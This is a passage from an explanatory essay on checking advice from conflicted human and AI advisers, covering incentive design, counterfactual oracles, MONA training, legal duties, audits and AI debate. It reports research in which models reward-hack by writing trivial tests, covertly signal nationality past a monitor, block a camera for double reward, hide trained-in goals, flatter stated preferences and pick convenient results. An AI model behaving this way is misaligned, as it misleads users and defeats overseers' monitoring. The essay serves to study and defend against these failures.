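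If the chief executive gives her adviser 1% of what the project gains, he expects $60,000 from buying the competitor and $10,000 from building in-house, so he recommends buying. She can find out how much he thinks the purchase is worth, without randomising, by selling him shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays 0.1% of the gain, the first costs $500, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. He expects each share to pay $6,000, so he buys the first six, which cost up to $5,500, and declines the seventh, at $6,500. She can infer that he values the purchase at between $5.5 million and $6.5 million. He expects to make $18,000 on these shares, compared with $500 if he had recommended building in-house and bought only one.

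Under this scheme, she learns only the recommendation and the expected gain. She cannot also pay him for correctly stating the risk of a large loss, because he would then have a reason to recommend whichever option had risks that were easy to state correctly. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if she consults several experts, none of them should be able to bet against the project, since they could then profit from its failure.

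A share in the outcome also has to outweigh any other stake the adviser has. Suppose the competitor is worth only $37.5 million, so buying it for $40 million would lose her $2.5 million. The banker earns his $800,000 commission only if she buys. With a 1% share, her loss costs him $25,000, so he still recommends the purchase. He would have to bear more than 32% of the loss to do better by advising against it. His share can also cover only what she can measure. If she cares about keeping staff but his payment depends on profit, he will recommend too many redundancies.

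### Rewarding an answer that nobody reads

Developers face a version of the same problem when they train an AI system to make forecasts that people act on. If the system's score depends on what happens afterwards, it can improve the score by changing what people do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone and automatically scores it against what happens. In all other cases, people read the answer but the system receives no reward for it.

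The system is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by persuading readers. It does best by answering as if no one would read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of what causes the reward, in which no path leads from the answer through its readers to the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 with no published forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A system rewarded for accurate published forecasts would forecast 10.5, which would come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's errors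 on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because it predicted what profits would be if nobody saw the forecasts.

For some questions, that is what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a good warning should lead people to prevent what it predicts. But the design is poorly suited to advice about large choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if people test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The chief executive would similarly have to buy the competitor now and then without seeing the forecast, which again means making $40 million purchases at random.

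The paper also describes an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers, which gives it little room to manipulate anyone. But if the list contains "buy" and "do not buy", a one-word answer can still cost her $2.5 million.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An assistant that works on the purchase for months could steer her through harmless-looking steps. In March it might suggest criteria that favour growth, and in May it might recommend the competitor for scoring well on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, can teach an assistant to do this, because a reward in May also makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it did in March.

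Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The developer trains the system to maximise only the reward for its current step, and that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps
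- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time. This training method resembles Christiano's proposal for training on approval, which Farquhar and colleagues cite.

The MONA paper tested the method on three tasks, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model with ordinary training learned to write tests so easy that almost any program passed. It earned higher scores than the MONA model but did worse on the researchers' hidden tests.

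In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to signal it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A second model that monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

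The third task was a simple grid game in which a system could block a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms from the released results that an ordinary system did this 91.5% of the time and a MONA system with a perfect overseer never did. When the overseer had to learn what to approve of, the best version tested still never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

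The overseer must also judge each step without seeing the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the summaries, the loan model went back to signalling nationality. Their method also misses good plans that the overseer cannot understand. They do not recommend it for today's systems.

MONA's main weakness when applied to an adviser is that it does not prevent manipulation within a single step, such as one persuasive memo. It removes the reward for slanting the criteria in March to win approval in May, but the assistant still gains by making each memo as pleasing as possible. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot fix sycophancy.

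### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues, proposes a more radical change. Developers would build systems, called Scientist AI, that explain and predict but pursue no goals. If the chief executive asked such a system about the competitor, it would estimate the probability that the competitor's customers leave after a purchase, and it would have no preference about whether the chief executive buys.

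According to *AI Safety* (2026), this depends on "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of a prediction after people use it never influence the reward. The design also tracks the context of its evidence, so that the system does not simply imitate the biases of the people who wrote its training text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero, gives a mathematical argument for the design. The argument depends on assumptions about the training and how well the predictor generalises. LawZero's July 2026 announcement presents this work as a "framework", and developers still have to show that a working system meets its assumptions.

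*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful version could fail in the same ways as AI systems with goals. Someone also has to decide what to ask the system and what to do with its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that any real system has limited resources, so someone has already chosen which users it will serve.

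The main weakness for the chief executive is that a predictor with no goals can still be wrong. She will still tend to choose options that it overrates, and she cannot check its forecasts for the options she rejects. Removing the incentive to steer her would prevent much of the deliberate steering by the AI system itself, but unintentional errors would remain, and the people who control the system could still ask it slanted questions.

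### What the law requires

American law holds investment advisers and brokers to different standards. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, interprets this duty as requiring advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers, who usually earn commissions, have had to follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, since 2020. When they recommend an investment, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own first, but they may still earn commissions and generally have no duty to monitor the investment afterwards.

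Regulation Best Interest protects people who invest for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover a chief executive buying a company for her employer. She depends more on her contract with the banker, and such contracts often disclaim any fiduciary duty. He can still be liable. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages of about $76 million against RBC Capital Markets, which had advised an ambulance company on its sale while trying to earn fees from financing the buyer.

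Automated investment services that register as advisers owe the same duty as human advisers. It is less clear when the developer of a general AI assistant would count as an adviser. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, because disclosure might not be enough. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

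The European Union approaches the problem through manipulation instead of professional duties. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
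- She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators need not prove that anyone intended to distort a decision, because the effect is enough. But the thresholds exclude much steering. An assistant that tricks someone into buying a fitness tracker she does not need probably causes too little harm to be covered. She would also have to show that she would not have bought it otherwise, which is hard to establish for a single purchase. An assistant that gives the chief executive sound reasons for assuming 3% growth, and never mentions the case for 2%, may cause a large loss without using any technique that a court would call manipulative or deceptive.

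Some scholars would therefore extend fiduciary duties to technology companies. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, has argued since the 2010s that companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and co-authors proposed that AI systems should be loyal to the people who use them, and that developers should at least disclose any divided loyalties. Such a duty could cover one-sided advice that serves the developer, even if the advice uses no trickery.

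The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company that makes its money from advertising cannot put its users first while its directors owe duties to shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary might discourage stronger regulation. Their objection applies less to a company that funds its assistant through subscriptions.

Without such a law, the chief executive can put some of these duties in her contract with the supplier. The supplier could promise to accept no payment for recommendations, to show her the system prompt and to tell her when the prompt changes. If the supplier breaks a promise, she can claim for the breach without proving that it changed her mind about the competitor. She would first have to find out about the breach, though.

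## Checking the advice and testing the adviser

The AI assistant has now recommended buying the competitor for $40 million. The chief executive can check the recommendation and test the assistant itself. The quickest checks take a few minutes, while the most thorough require access to the assistant's internal workings, which usually only its developer has.

### Warning signs

She can watch for four signs while she works:

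- An option is missing without a reason. Her notes list building the product in-house, but the memo never mentions it.
- The evidence all points the same way. A $40 million purchase nearly always has something against it, so a memo without drawbacks suggests a one-sided search.
- The assistant urges her to hurry. If it tells her to sign by Friday, she should find out who set the deadline and what a week's delay would cost.
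- She can repeat the conclusion but not defend it. She tells a director that the competitor will grow by 3% a year, and has no answer when he asks why it wouldn't be 2%.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Another buyer may really be about to make an offer, for example. Urgency can also come from material the assistant has read. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tests AI recommenders with phrases such as "Decision needed within 24 hours" in descriptions of the options, and a seller could put similar phrases in a brochure.

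The fourth sign is easy to miss when the assistant has supplied both the conclusion and the arguments for it, as Claude Code did for most of the 50 analysts. A harder test is for the chief executive to argue for 2% growth. If she can't, she has probably heard the arguments for only one side.

### Finding the claims that matter

A long memo might contain 40 claims, and checking them all could take weeks. For each one, she can ask whether the recommendation would change if the claim were false. The assistant valued the competitor at about $42.9 million, based on cash flow of $3 million next year, growth of 3% and a required return of 10%. Changing one figure at a time, the value falls to the $40 million price if:

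- next year's cash flow is $2.8 million,
- growth is 2.5%, or
- she requires a return of 10.5%.

The case for buying therefore depends on three figures. She can check the cash flow, at least roughly, against bank statements and signed contracts. Nobody can verify the growth rate yet, but she can compare it with past growth. The required return is a judgement about how much risk the company should take, so no document can confirm it, and she should set it herself. A memo can easily hide these differences. If a paragraph gives four audited sales figures and then calls 3% growth "conservative", the forecast may seem as well supported as the sales.

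This check won't reveal a fact the assistant left out, such as a pending lawsuit. She can ask it which single fact would most easily reverse its recommendation and look for that fact herself.

### Asking the same question again

The chief executive can submit the same question and documents in 20 fresh sessions, with the assistant's memory switched off.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed such checks for choices with no verifiable right answer. They put 100 everyday and professional choices to seven language models, repeated each question ten times, then changed the order of the options or asked which was worse instead of better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an inconsistent answer at least once on 25 of the 100 choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 81.

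The models' stated confidence was unreliable. For example, the researchers asked whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models gave their confidence as 100% but changed their answers when asked again.

An inconsistent answer may only mean that the options are close. That is still worth knowing, because if the assistant recommends the purchase in only 11 of 20 sessions, its one confident memo gave her the wrong impression. Consistent answers are somewhat reassuring. In 30 other cases where experts had identified the better option, a model's answer matched theirs whenever it stayed the same after the question was repeated and reworded. But the researchers had chosen many of these cases because they had a clear answer, and a model can also be consistently wrong.

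Vardi and Sedoc also make the question narrower or broader. If the assistant recommends buying the competitor in general, but not if its largest customer leaves, the chief executive knows to talk to that customer first.

### Hiding and reversing her preference

She may have told the assistant that she wants to buy, or it may have this information from earlier conversations. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information affects answers to questions about company accounts. Telling GPT-5.2 that its answer was wrong did not reduce its accuracy on one set of questions. But adding invented details about the user's beliefs and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer reduced its accuracy from 87% to 49%. In 76% of its wrong answers, it did not acknowledge that these details had influenced it.

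The researchers work for Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses. They designed the details to mislead, so a real user's preferences probably do less harm. Using another model to filter out the details raised accuracy only to 67%, so leaving a preference out is safer than relying on software to remove it.

The chief executive should therefore start with sessions in which the assistant cannot tell what she wants. She can then measure how much her preference changes the answer by stating it in some sessions and stating the opposite in others. She should give no reasons for either preference, because a good reason to buy is evidence and ought to affect the answer.

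Suppose that in 20 fresh sessions the user says she favours buying, and the assistant recommends the purchase 15 times. In another 20, with the same documents, she says she opposes it, and the assistant recommends it six times. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. The assistant recommended buying in 21 of the 40 sessions. If the stated preference had no effect, those 21 sessions would be divided at random between the two groups of 20, and the chance that exactly k of them fell in the first group would be:

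C(21, k) × C(19, 20 − k) ÷ C(40, 20)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chances for k = 15 to k = 20 add up to 0.0052. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so p is about 0.0104, or roughly one in 100.

This is good evidence that the assistant's recommendation depends on what the user says she wants. The observed difference is 45 percentage points, although with so few sessions the true effect could plausibly be from about 15 to 65. The test does not show which recommendation is right, because the competitor may be a good purchase that the assistant criticises when the user sounds sceptical. The sessions with no stated preference remove that influence, but the assistant's other errors remain.

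A less clear result would not prove that the assistant is unbiased. If it had recommended buying in 14 sessions in one group and seven in the other, p would be 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05, but a true difference of 35 percentage points would still be serious.

Reversing the preference also differs from demanding criticism. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of invented study results. When the results showed a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 97% of responses if instructed to be brutally critical and in none if given a neutral request, as judged by another AI model. A harsh review of the purchase would therefore be weak evidence against it, since a good purchase might get one too.

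### Swapping the names

An assistant may also recommend an option because of what it associates with the name. Suppose a second company is for sale at the same price. The chief executive can swap the names on the two companies' accounts and ask again in fresh sessions. If the assistant recommends the competitor both before and after the swap, the accounts can't have determined its recommendation.

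*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* reports a similar test of four AI agents. In its medical task, the agents analysed invented health records in which an exposure did increase the risk of throat cancer. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 always concluded that the exposure was harmful when the records described it as alcohol, but did so only 12% of the time when they described it as COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed their conclusions, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed largely the same.

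An analyst can reasonably consider that alcohol is a more plausible cause of cancer than vaccination, but the agents also handled the evidence differently. After fitting the correct statistical model, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about four times as many further commands for vaccination as for alcohol. In 66% of the vaccination runs and 6% of the alcohol runs, it ended up preferring a flawed model that understated the harm. In other datasets, where the exposure was harmless and the same flaw made it look harmful, agents chose the flawed model only for alcohol.

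More specific instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccination. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. Before the assistant sees any figures, the chief executive can similarly specify how to calculate the competitor's value.

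The swap works only if the assistant relies on the documents she supplies. If it can search the web, it may find that the accounts belong to someone else. A company's name can also be a good reason for a different recommendation, for example if the company is known for losing staff. If the recommendation changes, she should ask the assistant which facts about the company would justify the change.

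### Redoing the analysis with other methods

Suppose that competent analysts could disagree about three parts of the valuation. Growth might be 2% or 3%. Next year's cash flow might be $3 million if last year's trend continues, or $2.7 million if it returns to its three-year average. The required return might be 10%, or 11% because small companies are risky. Together these choices give eight valuations:

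| Cash flow and required return | Value at 2% growth | Value at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0 million, 10% | $37.5 million | $42.9 million |
| $3.0 million, 11% | $33.3 million | $37.5 million |
| $2.7 million, 10% | $33.8 million | $38.6 million |
| $2.7 million, 11% | $30.0 million | $33.8 million |

Of the eight valuations, only the assistant's exceeds the $40 million price. It could still be the best, since the eight are not all equally plausible. But to justify the purchase, the chief executive needs good reasons for all three of its assumptions. If seven of the eight had exceeded $40 million, she could worry much less about which method the assistant had used.

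An AI assistant can produce all eight valuations in moments, but it can just as quickly find the one that suits a given conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied this by giving AI agents opposing beliefs and the same data. One of their four questions was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Some agents had instructions describing a researcher with pro-immigration views, others had instructions describing one with anti-immigration views, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one.

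The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between their findings was 72% as large as the gap between those of human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the immigration figures so that the data contained no real relationship.

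Miao and colleagues traced how the disagreement developed. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when each agent chose which model to report. At one point, two agents had found a similar negative effect. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and began adjusting for them.

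Reading the final reports would have exposed little of this. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the 160 reported analyses. Human experts examined 40 of them, and at least two out of three passed 31 of those.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with the results that other defensible methods would give. They define an "m-value" as the share of defensible analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction as the reported one, doubled to allow for both directions. A low m-value means the reported result is unusual. For the immigration question, the researchers used AI agents to produce 4,392 analyses for about $100. The assistant's valuation is the highest of eight, so its m-value is 2 × 1/8, or 25%. Eight analyses are too few to produce a very low m-value, and the m-value always depends on which methods count as defensible. The table is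 probably more useful to the chief executive, because it shows her which assumptions the purchase depends on.

### Which stage to audit

A similar experiment seems to contradict these results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents study immigration and support for social policy. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support made no detectable difference to their average estimates or their verdicts. In another version, the researchers asked the agents to select results that fitted this hypothesis. Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, though its estimates hardly changed. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, supported it in five runs, up from three.

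Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out a clear decision rule. Under ordinary instructions, a plan might require at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant before the hypothesis counted as supported. When Claude Code was told to find support, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

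These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, whereas the other two experiments looked at the result each agent chose to report. Suppose two assistants each calculate the eight valuations in the table. One favours the purchase and reports $42.9 million, while the other opposes it and reports $30 million. Both sets of valuations average $35.9 million, so comparing the averages would reveal no bias.

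This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average results in Miao's experiment also moved apart over the ten rounds. Those agents saw the results of each round before choosing what to try next, which gave their assigned beliefs more opportunity to affect the work than in Alizadeh's experiment, where the agents wrote a plan first. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared one belief with none, which would probably produce a smaller difference than the two opposing beliefs that Miao and colleagues compared. The experiments used different AI models too, and some models seem much steadier than others.

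The chief executive should therefore audit how the assistant got from its calculations to its recommendation. She needs a record of every valuation it tried, preferably one the software keeps automatically, so that she doesn't have to rely on the assistant's own account. She should also set a decision rule before the assistant starts, such as buying only if at least six of the eight valuations exceed $40 million, so that she can apply it herself.

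She should ask for the full range of results rather than the upper end. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and co-authors in which programming agents refused direct requests to produce significant results, but searched for them when the request described the search as a way to report uncertainty.

### Testing the assistant on past decisions

The chief executive can learn how the assistant performs more generally by testing it on old decisions with known outcomes. She might give it the accounts of companies that other firms bought five years ago, without any later information, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The assistant may have learned the outcomes from its training data, so she should remove the names and choose little-known companies where she can.

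This works best for measurable forecasts. Suppose the assistant overestimates growth by one percentage point on average, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of three points. She would need about (2.8 × 3 ÷ 1)², or 71, past companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. They should come from different periods, because an unexpected recession would make every forecast from the same year look too optimistic.

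Occasional steering is harder to detect. If the assistant steers in 2% of cases, the chance of seeing no steering in n independent cases is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3

That means 149 cases. With only 20, she would have a 33% chance of seeing it. The calculation also assumes that she always recognises steering when it happens, which is optimistic if detecting manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If she recognised it only half the time, she would need 299 cases.

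If she finds no steering in any of the 149 cases, she has fairly strong evidence that the assistant steers less than 2% of the time in cases like those. But her real purchase may differ from them. An assistant with a hidden instruction to promote deals above $10 million would pass every test on smaller ones. It might also recognise that she is testing it and behave well until she stops. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study AI systems that notice a test without mentioning it.

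She can make a test harder to recognise by using real documents and large sums, and by mixing test cases with ordinary work. But old accounts with the names removed may still look like a test. The developer may also update the assistant afterwards, and she can't assume her results apply to the new version.

### What developers' audits add

A customer can examine only what an assistant writes, but the assistant's developer can also measure and alter the activity inside the model, or make the model continue from words it would not have chosen. Auditors use these methods to look for hidden aims that ordinary conversation might never reveal.

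In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such methods work on models with known secrets. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties or too much deference to users, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58% when it used the most effective tool, which gave the model many varied passages of text to continue.

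Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped in some cases, but the best questioning tools did better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. But it did little better than ordinary conversation when a model had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession.

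No method worked best for everything. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Giving it summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program raised this to 41. The same summaries reduced the number of attempts in which it found a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37.

These figures may understate what a developer can do, because the investigator was a fairly small AI model. They may also overstate it, because the investigator started from the premise that there was something to find. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

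The chief executive can ask the assistant's developer which version the auditors examined, whether they looked for commercial favouritism, and how often their methods find aims that someone has planted on purpose. The detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that training has left the assistant with a hidden aim, and an audit that would detect 58% of such aims finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls to:

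(0.05 × 0.42) ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) ≈ 2.2%

The developer's audit covers only aims that come from training. It does not cover a hidden instruction that a bank later adds to the system prompt, or a forecast that the competitor's owner plants online.

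## Hearing several advisers and an opponent

The chief executive can ask one adviser to argue for buying the competitor and another to argue against it. The second adviser then has good reason to look for planted forecasts and other faults in the case for buying. Governments have long tried to organise disagreement this way, and researchers have recently tested it with AI advisers. Opposition usually helps when a single adviser might be on the wrong side. It helps much less when the advisers make the same mistakes, or when the person judging between them cannot follow the decisive point.

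### Multiple advocacy in government

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents should organise their officials' disagreements instead of discouraging them. He said a president must make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the choice.

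Resources include competence, persuasive skill and access to the leader. The executive who wants to buy the competitor may have a banker, an AI assistant and a month to prepare, while the head of product development has a weekend to prepare the case for building in-house. The executive's better-prepared case will then probably win, whatever its merits.

George wanted a neutral manager, or "custodian", to oversee the process. A national security adviser who runs the discussion while favouring one policy is poorly placed to do this, and critics doubted that a neutral official would have enough influence. Multiple advocacy also takes time, so it is harder in a crisis, when a leader most needs to hear every side.

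*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites an account of how President Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, but the question had never reached the president because neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. A formal study then helped bring it to him. Disagreement inside an organisation is therefore not enough if nobody has the job of voicing it.

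### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

When everyone already agrees, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever he thinks of it. This works less well than real disagreement. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this tendency by putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and others contained a real minority. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. A real minority reduced the tendency more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it affected how confident the group was.

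*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew believed the position he was arguing. The sincere dissenter improved the number and quality of the group's solutions more than any of the devil's advocates did. Charlan Nemeth argues in *how to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that sincere dissent makes people consider more alternatives even when the dissenter is wrong. An appointed critic can also lose influence over time. One account of Vietnam policy describes how officials "domesticated" their devil's advocates by listening politely and carrying on as before.

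An AI assistant told to oppose the purchase is a devil's advocate, so the chief executive may not take it very seriously. But these experiments measured how groups think and search, not the value of the facts a critic finds, and a pending lawsuit matters just as much if an insincere critic discovers it. An assigned opponent is therefore more useful for finding evidence than for changing the board's attitude, and a director who sincerely opposes the purchase is worth hearing as well.

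### What rivals reveal

Economists have worked out when opposed advisers reveal more than a single adviser would. In the simplest case, the chief executive can verify the facts once someone shows them to her.

Suppose she would value the competitor at $38.5 million based on what she already knows. She doesn't know that it owns a patent worth $3 million and faces a lawsuit that will cost it $4 million. The banker, who earns his commission only if she buys, shows her the patent, which raises her valuation to $41.5 million. The head of product development wants the $40 million for his own project, so he shows her the lawsuit. Her valuation falls to $37.5 million, which is correct, and she doesn't buy.

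She did not need to understand either man's motives. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed why this can work in general. If the missing facts would change her decision, one of two truly opposed advisers gains by supplying them. But that adviser has to know them. The lawsuit stays hidden if the head of product development has never heard of it, or if revealing it would embarrass both men.

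Opposition can also defeat an adviser who chooses what to investigate. In the earlier example, such an adviser got the chief executive to buy 60 of 100 companies, although 30 of those 60 were bad. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica later extended their model of persuasion to rival advisers. Suppose a second adviser wants her to refuse. She requires a 50% chance that a company is good, and each of the 60 has exactly that chance. If the second adviser runs a test that identifies just one of the good companies, 29 of the other 59 are good, or 49%, so she turns all 59 down. The first adviser can respond with a further test that brings some of them back above 50%. As long as she is unsure about any company, one of the advisers gains by investigating it further, so they stop only when she knows which companies are good. She then decides correctly on all 100 instead of 70. This assumes investigation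 is free and any test is possible.

Advocates can be cheaper than a neutral investigator when investigation is costly, as Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999. In a simplified version of their model, looking for evidence in favour of the purchase takes $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and the same is true of looking for evidence against it. The chief executive buys if only favourable evidence turns up and walks away if only unfavourable evidence does. If both or neither turn up, she keeps negotiating. She cannot observe effort, so she can tie pay only to her decision.

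She can't reward a neutral investigator for a decision to keep negotiating, since he could earn that reward by doing nothing. So she pays him a bonus if she buys or walks away:

- If he searches one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus.
- If he searches both and reports honestly, his chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because evidence on the second side may cancel out the first.

The second search raises his chance of earning the bonus by only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.08, or $125,000, to justify the effort. His average pay is then $60,000 for $20,000 worth of effort. If she hires two advocates instead, each earns a bonus when the decision favors his side, which happens 24% of the time if both search. A bonus of about $41,700 is enough for each, and she pays the two a total of $20,000 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no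 bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches.

An AI assistant does not need a bonus to keep searching, so this argument applies to it only partly. Separate assignments can still help if the assistant's own search is one-sided. But each advocate has a reason to hide whatever hurts his case, so the chief executive relies on the other advocate to find it.

Getting honest advice is harder when she cannot verify it, as with a growth forecast. A single biased adviser can credibly give her only a range. In 2001 Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied consulting two fully informed experts in turn. If both want her to bid too much, hearing both is never better than hearing one. If one wants her to bid too much and the other too little, hearing both always helps, though a single round still does not reveal everything. In some cases, rebuttals reveal the rest.

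She can learn more when a decision has several parts. Suppose the banker wants her to overpay but does not care how many of the competitor's staff she keeps, while the head of personnel wants her to keep too many but does not care about the price. If both know the right answer to both questions, she should ask the banker about staff and the head of personnel about price, since neither gains by misleading her. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that when two experts are biased in different directions, there are generally questions that each has no reason to answer falsely, even if the biases are large. In practice, the banker may know little about staffing. The method also requires knowing what each adviser wants, which is difficult if one is an AI assistant whose bias comes from its training.

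### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things, and the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

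A debate can be short even when the full argument is long. Suppose one assistant claims the competitor's 200 customer contracts bring in $12 million a year, when they bring in $11 million. Its opponent asks it for the total of each half and picks a half where the total is wrong. They split that half the same way, and after at most eight rounds they are arguing about a single contract, which the chief executive can read. Irving and colleagues use the same method for counting prime numbers. In their idealised model, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, including many that would take far too long to work through.

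The method depends on the honest side being able to find the mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem called obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. A debater defending a false answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the other side has no simple reply. For example, a growth forecast might depend on 100 assumptions, each 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The opponent can correctly say that the forecast is probably wrong, but any single assumption he challenges is almost certainly true.

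The judge may also fail to understand a decisive reply, or prefer the better speaker. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether people could judge debaters who were much better than them at persuasion and deception. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests that judges give probabilities, so they can admit when they have learned little from a debate. In the worst case, they can fall back on ruling for a side only if it has proved its point. The chief executive could follow that rule by declining the purchase unless its advocate proves the case, though she would miss some good companies whose value nobody can prove.

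### How well people judge debates

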